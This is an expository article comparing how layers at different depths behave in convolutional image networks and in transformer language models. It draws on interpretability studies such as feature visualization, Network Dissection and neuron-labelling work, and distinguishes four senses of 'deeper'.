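# What depth means in vision networks and in language models

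## What a layer is, and the two accounts of what layers do

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a series of processing steps. Each step is a layer, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Millions or billions of numbers, called weights, determine how the layers transform their inputs. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the weights until the outputs are right on a large set of examples, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a particular layer does.

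In the usual account of networks that process images, layers near the input respond to edges, later layers to textures and then parts of objects, and the last layers to whole objects. Researchers have proposed that in language models, the networks behind chatbots, early layers join fragments of words, middle layers build up information about the text, and late layers use that information to predict the next word. Both accounts can seem to describe the same progression from simple processing near the input to sophisticated processing near the output. Whether they do depends on what "deeper" means, which depends partly on how the two kinds of network work.

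### Units and convolutional layers

The basic element of a layer is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes a set of numbers xᵢ, multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and puts the sum through a fixed function F. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, write this as

hⱼ = F(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

The graph of F has to bend somewhere. If it were a straight line, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A common choice for F leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

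In the oldest general design, every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. This is wasteful for images, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers and a single unit would need a weight for each. A convolutional neural network (CNN) needs far fewer weights because of two restrictions. Each unit connects only to a small patch of the layer below, which suits pictures because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. All the units of one channel also share the same weights, so the channel acts as one small filter that slides across the whole picture. A 3×3 filter over three colours has 27 weights and one constant, however large the picture. Its responses form a grid called a feature map, and a layer usually holds many filters, each with its own map. (In this literature, "unit" can mean one cell of a map or the whole channel.) Many CNNs also have pooling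 steps, which replace each small neighbourhood of a map with its average or maximum, so that a slight shift of the picture changes the result less.

### How much of the picture a unit covers

Because each filter covers only a small patch, a unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can influence it, grows gradually with depth. In a stack of layers with 3×3 filters that move one position at a time (a stride of 1), a unit in the first layer covers 3 pixels across. A unit in the second layer draws on three neighbouring first-layer units, whose overlapping fields together span 5 pixels. Each further layer adds two pixels, so it would take 112 layers for one unit's field to span the whole 224-pixel photograph.

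A larger stride speeds this up a good deal. If every filter moves two positions at a time, neighbouring first-layer units sit two pixels apart, second-layer units four apart, and so on, and the fields grow to 3, 7 and then 15 pixels. Seven layers are then enough for the photograph. For filters of width k and stride s, the field r of a unit in layer l is

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

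with r₀ = 1 for a single pixel. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) supplies derivations and a software library for such calculations. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, also go through the calculation in the other direction, from a unit to the later units that it can influence.

The formula gives an outer limit on the receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that influence within the field follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre, and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. A unit whose theoretical field spans the whole photograph may still depend mostly on a patch in the middle.

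Locality therefore limits the early layers of a CNN to small patterns. A unit with a 7-pixel field cannot respond to a 100-pixel-wide face as a whole, because nearly all of the face lies outside the region that can affect it. A unit with a very large field can still respond to a plain edge, though, and the formula does not imply that the layers in between will respond to textures or parts of objects. Finding out whether they do requires examining trained networks.

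### Transformer layers

Language models, and many recent image networks, use a different design, the transformer. A language transformer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Each layer updates the vector at every position with two operations. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a score against every permitted position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. The second operation, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles each position separately. It consists of units of the kind defined above, followed by another set of weighted sums that returns the result to the original length. Some models run attention and then the MLP, while others run both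 in parallel on the same input.

The training task determines which positions attention can draw on. Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it (autoregressive training), so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If it could draw on later ones, the model could copy the answer. Within that limit, attention works at any distance, so the thousandth token can draw on the first in layer one. Some designers restrict certain layers to a window of nearby tokens, but attention doesn't require this.

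A vision transformer (ViT) processes an image in much the same way. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels makes 196 such patches. In the standard version, every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on.

A transformer has no counterpart to the CNN's 3, 5, 7 progression. It may learn to combine near things first and distant things later, but its architecture does not require that order. Trained models vary. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times, notes that the mixing of information between tokens often peaks in early layers and, in models such as Llama, can also be high in the middle layers.

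### The residual stream, and features as directions

A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. If xₗ is the vector that enters layer l and fₗ stands for everything the layer computes, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

This is a residual connection. In a network of three layers, the final vector is the sum x₃ = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), which still includes the original input as a term. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their account of transformers around this running sum, which they call the residual stream. Information can pass a layer unchanged. If a researcher removes a layer, one term drops out and the later terms shift somewhat, but the sum remains, which helps explain how a model can keep working with a layer missing.

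Many CNNs also have residual connections, so these alone do not distinguish vision networks from language models. However, some of the best-known studies of what image units respond to used older networks without residual connections, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a sentence is in French. One unit may carry a feature alone, or the feature may lie in a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many units. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives a clear example of a direction in its study of what happens when a model receives a word in several pieces. The researchers ranked such words by a score they call canonicity, labelled the top fifth successes and the bottom fifth failures, and discarded the rest. They then averaged each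 group's residual-stream vectors, taken at the last piece of the word and at a fixed early layer, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is the direction. To score a new word, they projected its vector onto that direction. The scores separated successes from failures, both for words on their own and for words inside Wikipedia sentences, without anyone having to find a single unit that represents success. Discarding the middle three-fifths makes the separation look cleaner than it would be over all words, and the researchers acknowledge that they did it for this reason.

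### From the last vector to a prediction

A language model ends with an output matrix, which has one set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by this matrix gives one number per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An image classifier ends in a similar way, with labels such as "beagle" in place of tokens, but it usually gives one answer for the whole picture, while a language model gives one at every position.

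Since every layer of a transformer adds to the same vector, a researcher can also multiply a vector from the middle of the network by the output matrix and see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This trick is known as the logit lens. To say how far such an early prediction lies from the final one, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a final distribution P and an early one Q it is

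D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose the finished model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while a middle layer gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.37. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and a study's results depend on the order it uses.

A related quantity, entropy, measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is about 0.69 for the even split between cat and dog and 0.33 for the lopsided one. Entropy can fall without the prediction getting better. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 90 per cent, the entropy is the same whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

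### From edges to objects, and the four stages

The idea that image networks progress from simple patterns to complicated ones shaped their design before most of the evidence for it existed. Hadji and Wildes trace CNNs back to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, whose alternating layers loosely imitated two types of cell in the visual cortex, and in which each feature map responded most strongly to one type of pattern. They describe modern networks cautiously, writing that "it is advocated" that the layers begin with edges, go on to parts and finally cover the whole object. They also complained in 2018 that empirical work on the inside of CNNs consisted largely of visualisations. The four-step version (edge, texture, part, object) still relies heavily on pictures of what activates individual units.

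Lad, Lee and colleagues made the corresponding proposal for language models in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025, first posted in 2024). They deleted layers from trained models or swapped neighbouring ones, and found that the middle of the network tolerated this far better than the two ends. This suggested to them that layers at different depths do different jobs. Based on this and other measurements, they proposed four stages.

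| Stage | Proposed function | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins word pieces and nearby tokens into representations of whole words or entities | Attention favours nearby tokens; deleting the earliest layers does heavy damage |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features that depend on the task and on the entities in the text | Small classifiers (probes) can read such features from the vectors, while the logit lens is still far from the final output |
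| Prediction ensembling | Many components jointly turn features into candidate next tokens | KL divergence from the final output drops steeply; neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Suppresses features and tokens no longer needed and settles the final distribution | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them; entropy tends to fall |

The evidence for separating the last two stages is that the prediction keeps approaching its final form even as neurons that promote tokens become less common. These neurons are densest about 85 per cent of the way through the layers and thin out over roughly the last tenth of the network, so something else must be refining the prediction there.

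*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, whose full title still ends in a question mark, has changed between versions. An earlier version called the scheme "a framework" and named the last stage residual sharpening. The abstract published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, calls the scheme "a hypothesis" and renames the stage residual calibration. Both changes weaken the claim slightly. Sharpening concentrates a distribution, whereas calibration could make a model either more or less sure. Later papers use both names, with sharpening in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) and calibration in *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026).

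Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that more than one stage may be under way in the same layer. They also note that they did not isolate what makes one model differ from another, and that their measurements are averages over many tokens, so an individual token may be processed differently.

That last caveat matters because a curve averaged over all tokens would hide differences between them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models settle easy predictions, such as function words, in early layers and need later ones for content words, facts and reasoning. The same paper proposes a rival description, "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers propose very common words as statistical guesses and the rest of the network revises them heavily. On the four-stage view, early layers have hardly begun to predict anything. The disagreement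 may be smaller than it sounds, since a vector with little information about the next token could well produce a list of common words when the logit lens applies the output matrix to it. Whether those words count as a guess depends on how we interpret the logit lens as well as on what the model does.

Another scheme, by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, has three stages, which *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* describes as mixing, compression and refinement. Like the four-stage scheme of Lad and colleagues, it starts with tokens exchanging information and ends with late layers refining the prediction. The schemes differ in the middle, where Lad and colleagues describe layers building features, while the three-stage scheme has a few enormous values in the residual stream compressing its contents into a simpler form. This compression did not appear consistently in the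 looped models studied in the paper.

Of the four stages, detokenization has some of the most direct support. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* intervened on models' internal states and found that word pieces are joined mainly in the early layers of every architecture it covered. Models that make predictions about tables of data provide indirect support. *Is One Layer Enough?* compares their stages with those of language models and notes that early layers are easier to skip when the model has a better encoder for its input. We would expect this if early layers mostly convert raw input into a usable form, although the paper offers the comparison as an analogy.

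### Four things "deeper" can mean

The vision account describes what the features are, while the language account mostly describes a different quantity, how far the vector has moved from the input towards the output. The word "deeper" can express at least four different claims.

One is that the features are more complex, as a dog's head is more complex than an edge. This kind of complexity has no agreed unit, and researchers often judge it by eye.

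Another account is that a unit or vector in a later layer combines a wider span of the input, measured in pixels or tokens. In a CNN, each ordinary convolution increases the maximum possible span, whereas in a transformer that maximum is already at its largest in the first layer.

Depth can also mean more computing steps that depend on one another, as in long division, where each line needs the result of the line above. In a network with residual connections, the number of layers is only an upper limit on the number of dependent steps. In x₂ = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₀ + f₀(x₀)), the second layer has access to what the first one added, but if it makes no use of it, the two layers in effect work in parallel. Real models may have far fewer dependent steps than layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* cites work from 2025 which concluded that deeper language models do not use their additional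 layers for more involved computation.

Finally, a deeper state can be one closer to the format of the output. At each position, an autoregressive language model starts with the vector of the current token and must finish with a vector that predicts the next token. Across the layers, perhaps gradually, the vector must therefore shift from mainly representing the current token to mainly predicting the next one. An image classifier must similarly turn its representation of the image into one that predicts a label.

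In a CNN that sorts photographs, the four tend to rise together. The field widens and the possible steps accumulate by construction, and because the labels name whole objects, the state nearest the output also has the widest and most complex content. People working on such networks therefore had little reason to distinguish the four. In a language model, the four don't always rise together. If the next word is "the", the last layer has to hold something quite simple, perhaps simpler than what the middle layers held about the people and events in the sentence. In that case, the vector closest to the output doesn't have the most complex features. It therefore matters which of the four each method in the following sections measures, because a result about span, for example, is not evidence about complexity.

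## What units respond to in image networks

A filter in the first layer of a CNN multiplies pixels directly, so researchers can draw its weights as a small picture and see what pattern it matches. The weights of a third-layer filter apply to the outputs of the second layer, so drawing them produces nothing recognisable. For years this mostly limited researchers to the first layer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced responses in later layers back to the pixels that caused them, and their pictures became early evidence for the progression from edges to objects.

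### Tracing a response back to the pixels

The network they examined had eight layers, the first five of them convolutional. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. Its design closely followed AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

Zeiler and Fergus passed a photograph through the network, chose one response in one feature map and set every other response in that layer to zero. They then worked back towards the image, reversing each layer's operations. To undo max pooling, they put each value back at the position of the original maximum, which they had recorded during the forward pass. Next they replaced negative values with zero, as the network itself does. Then they applied the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the patch it came from. The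 result was an image of the structures in the photograph that had produced the response.

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected feature maps in layers 2 to 5 and projected each map's nine strongest responses to photographs outside the training set back to pixels. Maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Maps in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 had maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The first layer needed no projection. AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, so Zeiler and Fergus gave their own network smaller filters and a shorter stride, which also made it more accurate.

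The photographs alone were sometimes misleading. Nine patches for one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to the grass behind the objects. To check the method, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across some photographs and found that a map's response fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. The same test showed that the strongest response in a layer isn't always the one that matters for the classifier's answer. In a picture of a car, the most active layer-5 map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the answer depended most on a wheel.

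A unit's nine top responses show little about the weaker ones that make up most of its activity. Zeiler and Fergus also based their descriptions of the layers on their own reading of the pictures, and did not count how many maps fitted each description.

### Generating an image for a unit

Another approach, activation maximisation, does without a photograph. It starts with an image x of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's response a, and adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it:

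x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the image should show what activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) applied the method to GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier also known as InceptionV1.

Optimising an image to excite a unit, without further constraints, produces fine, high-contrast noise that resembles no photograph. The researchers obtained recognisable pictures by penalising fine detail, or by slightly shifting, rotating and scaling the image before each step so that only robust patterns survived. A second model trained on real photographs can make the results look even more natural, but then it is hard to know whether a detail came from the network under study or from the second model.

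A single generated image can also mislead. For one unit in a middle layer, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the images had mostly fur texture in common. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that excited the unit showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Someone who saw only the first image would probably have thought the unit detected part of a dog.

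Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of this work, gives the familiar sequence of edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* goes through GoogLeNet layer by layer and shows a less tidy sequence. In the earliest layers it covers, 3a and 3b, units respond to local textures. Dogs' eyes appear in 4a, and wheels and dogs on leashes appear in 4c. From 4d on, some units respond to several unrelated things. Many units in 4e distinguish between animal species, but others still respond to textures such as bread and cauliflower. One unit there responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars. The appendix describes the pictures for 5b, the last layer it covers, as "mostly nonsensical collages".

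Units in the layer nearest the labels are therefore the hardest to describe individually in terms of objects. The researchers took units like the one that responds to cats, foxes and cars as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to interpret.

Units in early layers are easier to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families, using generated images, photographs and the weights between layers. Most first-layer units respond to an edge at a particular angle or to a contrast between colours. Some second-layer units respond to an edge regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond to longer lines, and others respond to small curves and corners. Units that respond to circles and triangles appear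 in the fourth layer.

By the fifth layer, some units respond to boundaries between objects, parting fur or very small heads, while others still respond to simple arrangements of colour. The usual account leaves out some early features. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports the unexpected discovery of fifteen units in the fourth layer that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other.

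Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call their families of units ad hoc and admit that they spent only a few minutes on many of the units. Some later work no longer analyzes single units. Gorton (2024), for example, studied the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions chosen from a larger learned set.

### Counting detectors layer by layer

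In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score, rather than judgement by eye, to identify what units respond to. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies.

For each unit k, they found the level of response that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole image set. The positions above that level form a mask Mₖ. They then compared the mask with the region L꜀ that carries the label for a concept c, adding up areas over all the relevant images:

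IoU = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L꜀| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L꜀|

The score, called intersection over union, is the overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. If a mask covers 100 pixels and a label covers 300, and 40 pixels belong to both, the score is 40/360, or about 0.11. Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score for any concept exceeded 0.04, and labeled it with the concept that scored highest.

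That threshold is stricter than it looks because the masks are small. A mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the image area scores only 0.1 even if it lies entirely inside a concept that covers 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, no unit can qualify as a detector for a concept that covers more than about an eighth of the area. The researchers report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

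*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, while more object and part detectors appear in the fifth. It also gives figures for each layer based on human ratings. One group described what each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes seemed to respond to, and others judged whether the descriptions fitted. The table shows each type's share of the units whose descriptions passed, so the percentages count human descriptions, not IoU detectors.

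| Layer | Units with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Material or scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 63% | 33% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 36% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 5% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 18% | 26% | 5% | 44% | 7% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 7% | 28% | 7% | 49% | 9% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 6% | 12% | 8% | 59% | 15% |

The usual account fits the early and late layers well here, but not the middle ones, because objects are already the largest group in the third layer and parts never make up more than 8 per cent.

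Some of those early "objects" may be something simpler. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues complained that Network Dissection often gave object labels to units in layers where object detection seemed implausible. One unit's closest match was a cat, but it appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left. The automatic labels are also least reliable near the input. Raters in a study by Zhou and colleagues accepted 37 per cent of them in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth. A person labelling a unit from a set of photographs could make a similar mistake and write "sky" when the unit responds to smooth blue.

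Evidence for a separate stage of parts is stronger in some other networks. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers, also trained on scenes. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, the most parts of any layer. Parts came before objects, as expected, although a difference of three kinds of part is small. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) compared a network trained on ImageNet's object labels with one trained on scene labels. The ImageNet network had more part units, most of them around the fourth layer, while the scene network had more object units even though it was trained without object labels. This makes sense if units tend to respond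 to the components of whatever the network is trained to label, since scenes consist of objects and objects consist of parts.

Part structure seems to fade near the output. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same facial feature in photographs of five dogs. In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose changed the responses more consistently from dog to dog than covering a random area did, but by layer 7 the difference had almost disappeared. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports a related result for VGG-16. People find an object cut at a natural joint more similar to the original than one cut elsewhere. The network's middle layers showed the same pattern, and its later layers showed the opposite.

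A unit can match an object without the network using it, so Bau, Zhu and colleagues forced units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to output zero and measured the effect on scene recognition. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts, out of the layer's 512, reduced it to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy across all 365 scene classes hardly changed. Results for the other classes were similar, so the object detectors contribute to the network's answers.

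Which detectors appear depends heavily on the task the network is trained on. Bau, Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by putting shuffled pieces of pictures back in order, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors in the fifth layer. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. Evidently, a convolutional design alone does not guarantee that object detectors will appear in the late layers.

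The difference between complexity and depth is clearer in a network that generates images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a 15-layer network that turns a random list of numbers into a picture of a kitchen. Units matching objects and parts were most common in the fifth layer, well before the layers that produce the pixels. So in image networks too, a state closer to the output format can have less complex content when the output is an image instead of a label.

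Another reason to treat the counts with care is that a layer with few detectors may hold just as much information about objects as a layer with many. Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the outputs of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, which mixes the units without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent, so the alignment between units and concepts is a real product of training. Zhou and colleagues later retrained the layers above, and the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy with the rotated outputs and 51.9 per cent with the unrotated ones.

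### Labelling units in vision transformers

Units in the early layers of a CNN have receptive fields too small to cover large objects, but a vision transformer has no such limit. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision transformers still progress from simple features in early layers to objects in later ones.

The researchers studied four ViTs with the same architecture but different training. One was trained on labelled images, DINOv2 on images without labels, MAE to fill in missing parts of images, and CLIP to match images with captions. Each model has 12 blocks, and the researchers labelled all 768 outputs of each block's MLP, for a total of 36,864 units across the four models.

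Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't need anyone to mark pixels. It uses CLIP, which can score how well a word fits a picture. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to 113,305 images, then searched a list of 20,000 common English words for the one that best fitted the unit's most activating images. The formula penalises words that fit many images in general.

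Colours were the largest category in the first block of every model and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, and made up almost half of the labelled units in the middle of MAE. Objects, machines, plants and animals dominated the late blocks. The number of different words used as labels rose from fewer than 100 in early blocks to about twice as many in late ones. In the first block of the model trained on labels, 19 units were labelled "green", while most words in later blocks appeared only once or twice.

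DINOv2 was a partial exception, as its number of different concepts fell slightly over the early blocks and then jumped in the last one. The researchers also used a separate model, trained on human ratings, to measure the complexity of the five images that activated each unit most. Average complexity rose steadily with depth in the other ViTs, but in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle, dipped and rose again at the end. This measure covers the whole photograph, so a unit that responds to a plain wheel would score highly if the wheels were in busy streets.

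The researchers labelled ResNet-50, a CNN, in the same way and found the same order, with more textures in its middle layers. The two designs thus share this progression, even though they differ in how similar their layers are to one another. A gradually widening receptive field cannot be the only cause. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may require several successive nonlinear steps, which would tie complexity to the number of dependent computing steps rather than to span. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

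The labels are less certain than the smooth trends suggest. In each layer, the researchers kept only units whose label scored above that layer's average. This left 309 to 331 of the 768 units, depending on the model, so the results exclude more than half. Because the cutoff was set separately for each layer, the study cannot show whether some layers are easier to label than others. With one fixed threshold, DINOv2 would have had more concepts, but the researchers report that the trends in the categories stayed the same. They also cite an earlier user study in which 55 to 80 per cent of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions fitted and 20 to 30 per cent of units had no simple label.

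The word list also limits what the study can show. After filtering, the labels used 1,450 different words, which the researchers sorted into categories with help from chatbots. The categories included 449 words for objects and machines and 45 for colours, but none was for edges. The study therefore supports the colour, texture and object steps of the traditional account but cannot confirm the first step, edges. English also has few everyday words for simple visual patterns. The 19 "green" units might differ in angle or spacing that no word on the list describes, in which case the doubling in concepts partly reflects the vocabulary. And because CLIP matches words to the whole picture, a unit that responds only to fur could easily be labelled "dog".

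### What object units respond to

The same doubt applies to CNNs. A unit that reliably responds to dogs may depend on a dog's outline, on its fur, or on an eye and a nose in any arrangement. Two studies from 2019 made this a well-known dispute. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People tended to name the shape, while CNNs tended to name the texture. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that could classify ImageNet photographs by adding up evidence from small patches, ignoring how the patches were arranged. If networks work this way, a late unit can have a huge receptive field and an object label without responding to the object as a whole.

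Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the shape-against-texture test was unfair to the networks. The texture often filled the background as well as the object, so the images contained more texture than shape. The texture also included colours and pieces of contour. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but the network may rely on a different cue in an ordinary photograph.

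Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts the overall shape. A 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail and mostly preserves edges. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83 per cent of its original accuracy with the 3×3 grid and 80 per cent with smoothed texture, but only 28 per cent with the 6×6 grid. Twenty human participants kept 76 per cent of theirs with the 6×6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

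Those figures are a weaker comparison of shape and texture than they seem, because the two treatments were not equally strong. The researchers found that the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, whereas shuffling small tiles left about 18 per cent of the shape. A network that relied heavily on texture might still perform well after losing half of it. The 80 per cent figure therefore shows that the network can tolerate some smoothing, but not that texture matters less than local shape.

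The results from the large tiles are harder to dismiss, and they partly support the older view. A network that keeps 83 per cent of its accuracy when the object is cut into nine shuffled pieces doesn't depend much on the complete outline. Brendel and Bethge's results with patches support the same conclusion. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call features the size of an eye or a wheel, because the "texture" in the 2019 images included fragments of contour that Burgert and colleagues count as local shape.

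Training also affects the results. With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 design kept 62 per cent of its accuracy with the small tiles, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65 per cent. Networks trained on images and text together came closest to the human pattern. These figures are based on each network's final answers, so they can't show which layer loses or ignores an object's overall shape. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work which found that deeper layers contain shape information but that classification does not consistently use it.

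In CNNs trained to recognise things, there is good evidence that units respond first to edges and colours, then to textures, and then to patterns typical of particular classes. Edges aside, the same order has good support in ViTs. Parts do not reliably form a separate stage, and calling many late units "object" detectors overstates what they respond to. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) reports that early layers in the CNNs studied could already separate broad groups of classes, and that later layers developed the detectors that separate one class from another. By this description, a late unit only has to respond to a feature that distinguishes, for example, one kind of dog from another, and a patch of fur or the shape of an ear may be enough.

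## What units respond to in language models

Researchers who study individual units in language models usually study those in the MLPs, which they usually call neurons. A neuron's input weights determine which text activates it, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream when active. Researchers can therefore describe a neuron by the text that activates it or by its effect on the prediction, whereas most studies of image units describe only what activates them.

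### The text that activates a neuron

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) came close to repeating the vision studies on text. The researchers used a model trained on text from Wikipedia, with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons in each MLP. They picked ten neurons per layer at random, 160 in all. They then ran the model on every opening of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 openings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They classed each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

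The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and between 65 and 80 per cent of the openings fitted at least one of these patterns. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more typical of layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 combined the two kinds of pattern, responding to text about the military that ended in "base" or "bases". A neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that had no obvious wording in common.

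Geva and colleagues also ran a test that didn't require human judgment. They took 1,600 neurons, deleted one token from each of a neuron's top 50 examples and measured how much its activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers. This supports the students' labels, but it mainly shows that upper neurons depend less on the last token. A neuron can draw on many words without representing anything very complicated.

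Only one student labelled each neuron, and the students had to use their own judgement to separate shallow patterns from semantic ones. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of these probably overlap, as "military" and "base" do, but many neurons still seem to respond to several different things.

### Joining word pieces and taking words apart

Neurons that respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic, were a serious obstacle for a group at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get around it by training models whose MLPs used a different function:

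SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). A feature spread evenly over many neurons loses most of its strength, which creates an incentive during training to represent it with a single neuron.

The researchers then judged neurons from the new and the ordinary models without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the new ones. At 64 layers, the largest size, the increase was smaller, from 33 to 42 per cent.

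With these models, Elhage and colleagues could study early neurons, on which they had made almost no progress before. Many responded to words that the tokenizer had split. One responded to "ing" only when the token before it was "Trend". Three others responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. The researchers called this de-tokenization. In the middle layers they found more abstract neurons, including one that responded only to numbers that count people.

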